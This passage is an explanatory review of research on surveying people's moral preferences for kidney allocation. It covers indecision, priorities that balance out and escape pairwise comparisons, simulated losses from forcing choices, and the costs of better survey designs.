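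Well-designed questions could tell some of these apart. Suppose each patient in one pair would gain 1 year of life, and each patient in another pair would gain 30. Someone who flips a coin because the patients are similar should do so equally often for both pairs, while someone who flips a coin because they hate to refuse a strong claim should do so more often for the second. Forced choices can't reveal this difference, because they depend only on which patient is ahead and by how much. McElfresh and colleagues also mention that people facing a moral choice may not want to "play god" and would rather leave the responsibility to someone or something else. None of the formulas covers this motive.

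### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si explain indecision by supposing that a person has several weighted priorities, such as saving the most years of life, helping parents and treating age groups alike. For any two patients, A and B, their model separately adds up the weighted evidence for each. The person is indifferent if both sums are small, and in conflict if both are large and nearly equal.

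In the invented cases below, a person is indifferent if the two sums add up to less than 0.25. Otherwise, they are in conflict if the sums differ by less than a quarter of their total.

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap, so it gives A the same slight advantage in both cases. A hospital might want to treat them very differently, for example by sending the first to an ethics committee and letting software settle the second.

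Flanigan and Si also coded the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews, partly with a language model, for signs of indecision such as hedging, self-correction and going back and forth. They found at least one sign in 18 transcripts, whereas only six participants had openly expressed uncertainty. However, hedging is common in ordinary speech, and two of the three pairs were difficult.

They prove that standard score models, including Bradley-Terry, are a special case of their model under two conditions. First, the thresholds are zero, so a person always leans one way and any hesitation is just noise. Second, what each priority favours in one case doesn't depend on what happens in the others. The second condition is easier to overlook, and violating it can do more damage than violating the first.

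### One kidney for each age group

Suppose two kidneys become available. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old are competing for the first, and another 30-year-old and 70-year-old for the second. A respondent wants one kidney to go to each age group.

| First kidney | Second kidney | One for each group? |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Young | No |
| Young | Old | Yes |
| Old | Young | Yes |
| Old | Old | No |

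Suppose a survey respondent wants one of two kidneys to go to a younger patient and the other to an older patient, but each question covers only one kidney. If the respondent thinks the other kidney is equally likely to go to either patient, they have equal reason to give either answer. Over many such questions, the answers split evenly and the fitted weight on age is zero. The respondent therefore appears indifferent to age, despite caring a great deal about how the kidneys are divided between age groups.

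Now suppose the respondent also cares a little about life-years, which favour the young. They assign 0.9 to splitting the kidneys evenly and add 0.05 for each kidney that goes to a younger patient. The wish for an even split cancels out of each individual comparison, so the answers reflect only the concern for life-years. A model fitted to these answers therefore gives both kidneys to younger patients. The respondent values that outcome at 0.10, compared with 0.95 for an even split and 0 for giving both kidneys to older patients.

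Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances out exactly, as it does here, people with and without that priority give the same pattern of answers and differ only in how consistently they answer.

A nearly balanced priority can be just as misleading. Suppose another respondent wants 55 percent of kidneys to go to the young and 45 percent to the old, and judges a policy by the total squared distance of the two groups' shares from their targets. With two kidneys, the total is 0.005 for an even split, 0.405 if both go to the young, and 0.605 if both go to the old. If one kidney goes to an old patient, giving the other to a young patient instead of an old one lowers the total by 0.60. If the first goes to a young patient, giving the other to an old patient instead of a young one lowers it by 0.40. On average, choosing the young patient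 is slightly better, and this holds for both kidneys. The model therefore gives both to the young, even though the respondent wanted a nearly even split.

These results depend on what respondents assume about the cases they aren't shown. Someone who expects older patients to be passed over in all other cases might choose the older patient each time, and a model of those answers would give both kidneys to older patients. Researchers can put the missing information into the question, as the food donation study did by showing how much each organisation had recently received. A kidney survey could show the ages of the last ten recipients. But researchers would have to guess in advance that some people care about the balance between age groups rather than, for example, between regions.

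### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the harm from forcing undecided people to choose. They left out concerns about the whole rule and gave each simulated respondent five priorities, one for each feature. The learner assumed the Bradley-Terry model throughout. Undecided respondents picked an answer in one of three ways. The table shows how much value the learned model lost, as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices available.

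| What undecided respondents did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, even though the fitted weights are off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. Most of the harm occurs in a few cases, as it does with equal weights.

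The direction of the errors would also mislead anyone reading the weights. In 38 of 40 runs, respondents who fell back on a single priority were given too much weight on their top feature. A committee might then conclude that these people cared about little else, when they had only used that priority to reach an answer.

In a further set of simulations, respondents could report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 when respondents had to choose, even though they then answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the learner threw away the undecided answers. Asking respondents whether they were torn or indifferent improved accuracy almost no further than a general "undecided" option.

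Indecision shows roughly how someone weighs one feature against another. If they choose a patient with one dependent over a patient who would gain four more years of life, they probably count the dependent as worth more than four years, but it could be five or fifty. If they can't decide, they probably count the dependent as worth about four.

The size of the gain is less certain for real people. The simulated respondents reported their indecision accurately, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the indecision button to avoid thinking. Their learning algorithm also selected its own questions, so the button may help less in a survey with random pairs. Even with simulated respondents, forcing a choice worked better where indecision was most widespread.

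### Better surveys and their price

Repeating questions is the best-tested remedy, but it is expensive and most participants don't finish. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, 29 of the 82 people answered every question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. Those who stay may be more patient or consistent than those who leave. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is enough when people's preferences are clear, or when 80 to 90 percent stability is acceptable. They want repeated questions for difficult decisions with grave consequences, such as who gets a kidney. Since people rarely changed their answers to easy pairs, researchers could save money by repeating only the pairs whose options a first model rates as close.

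The available evidence, which is indirect, gives little support to the idea that asking people to think harder would make their answers more stable. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, stability was 92.1 percent among answers that took at least nine seconds and 93.1 percent among all answers, so discarding quick answers would not have helped. But hard questions take longer, so these figures can't show how extra thought affects any one answer, and nine seconds alone with a screen is little time to deliberate. Discussion with other people, or a week to reflect, might work better. Either would take far more of each person's time, and a view changed through discussion could still reflect pressure from the group.

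An "undecided" option is easy to add to a survey, and people use it when they have it. Boerstler and colleagues point out, however, that the choice between two patients still matters to the patients when the person surveyed is indifferent. A hospital that learns where people are undecided still needs a rule for those cases, such as a lottery or a committee, and can't get that rule from the survey.

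Asking people directly for their priorities is the only one of these remedies aimed at concerns about the whole rule. Flanigan and Si suggest that people first describe their priorities in words and then compare cases, with software using those priorities to interpret their answers. They have not tried this with respondents. Turning words into a formula is difficult, because "save as many people as possible" could mean doing so in most cases or in every case, and the person may not know which they meant. Comparisons of single cases also can't supply the weight of a priority that balances out exactly, like the wish for one kidney per age group, even after the person has named that priority. Researchers would have to ask about whole policies, as the hospital study did, and comparing two policies properly takes more effort than comparing two patients.
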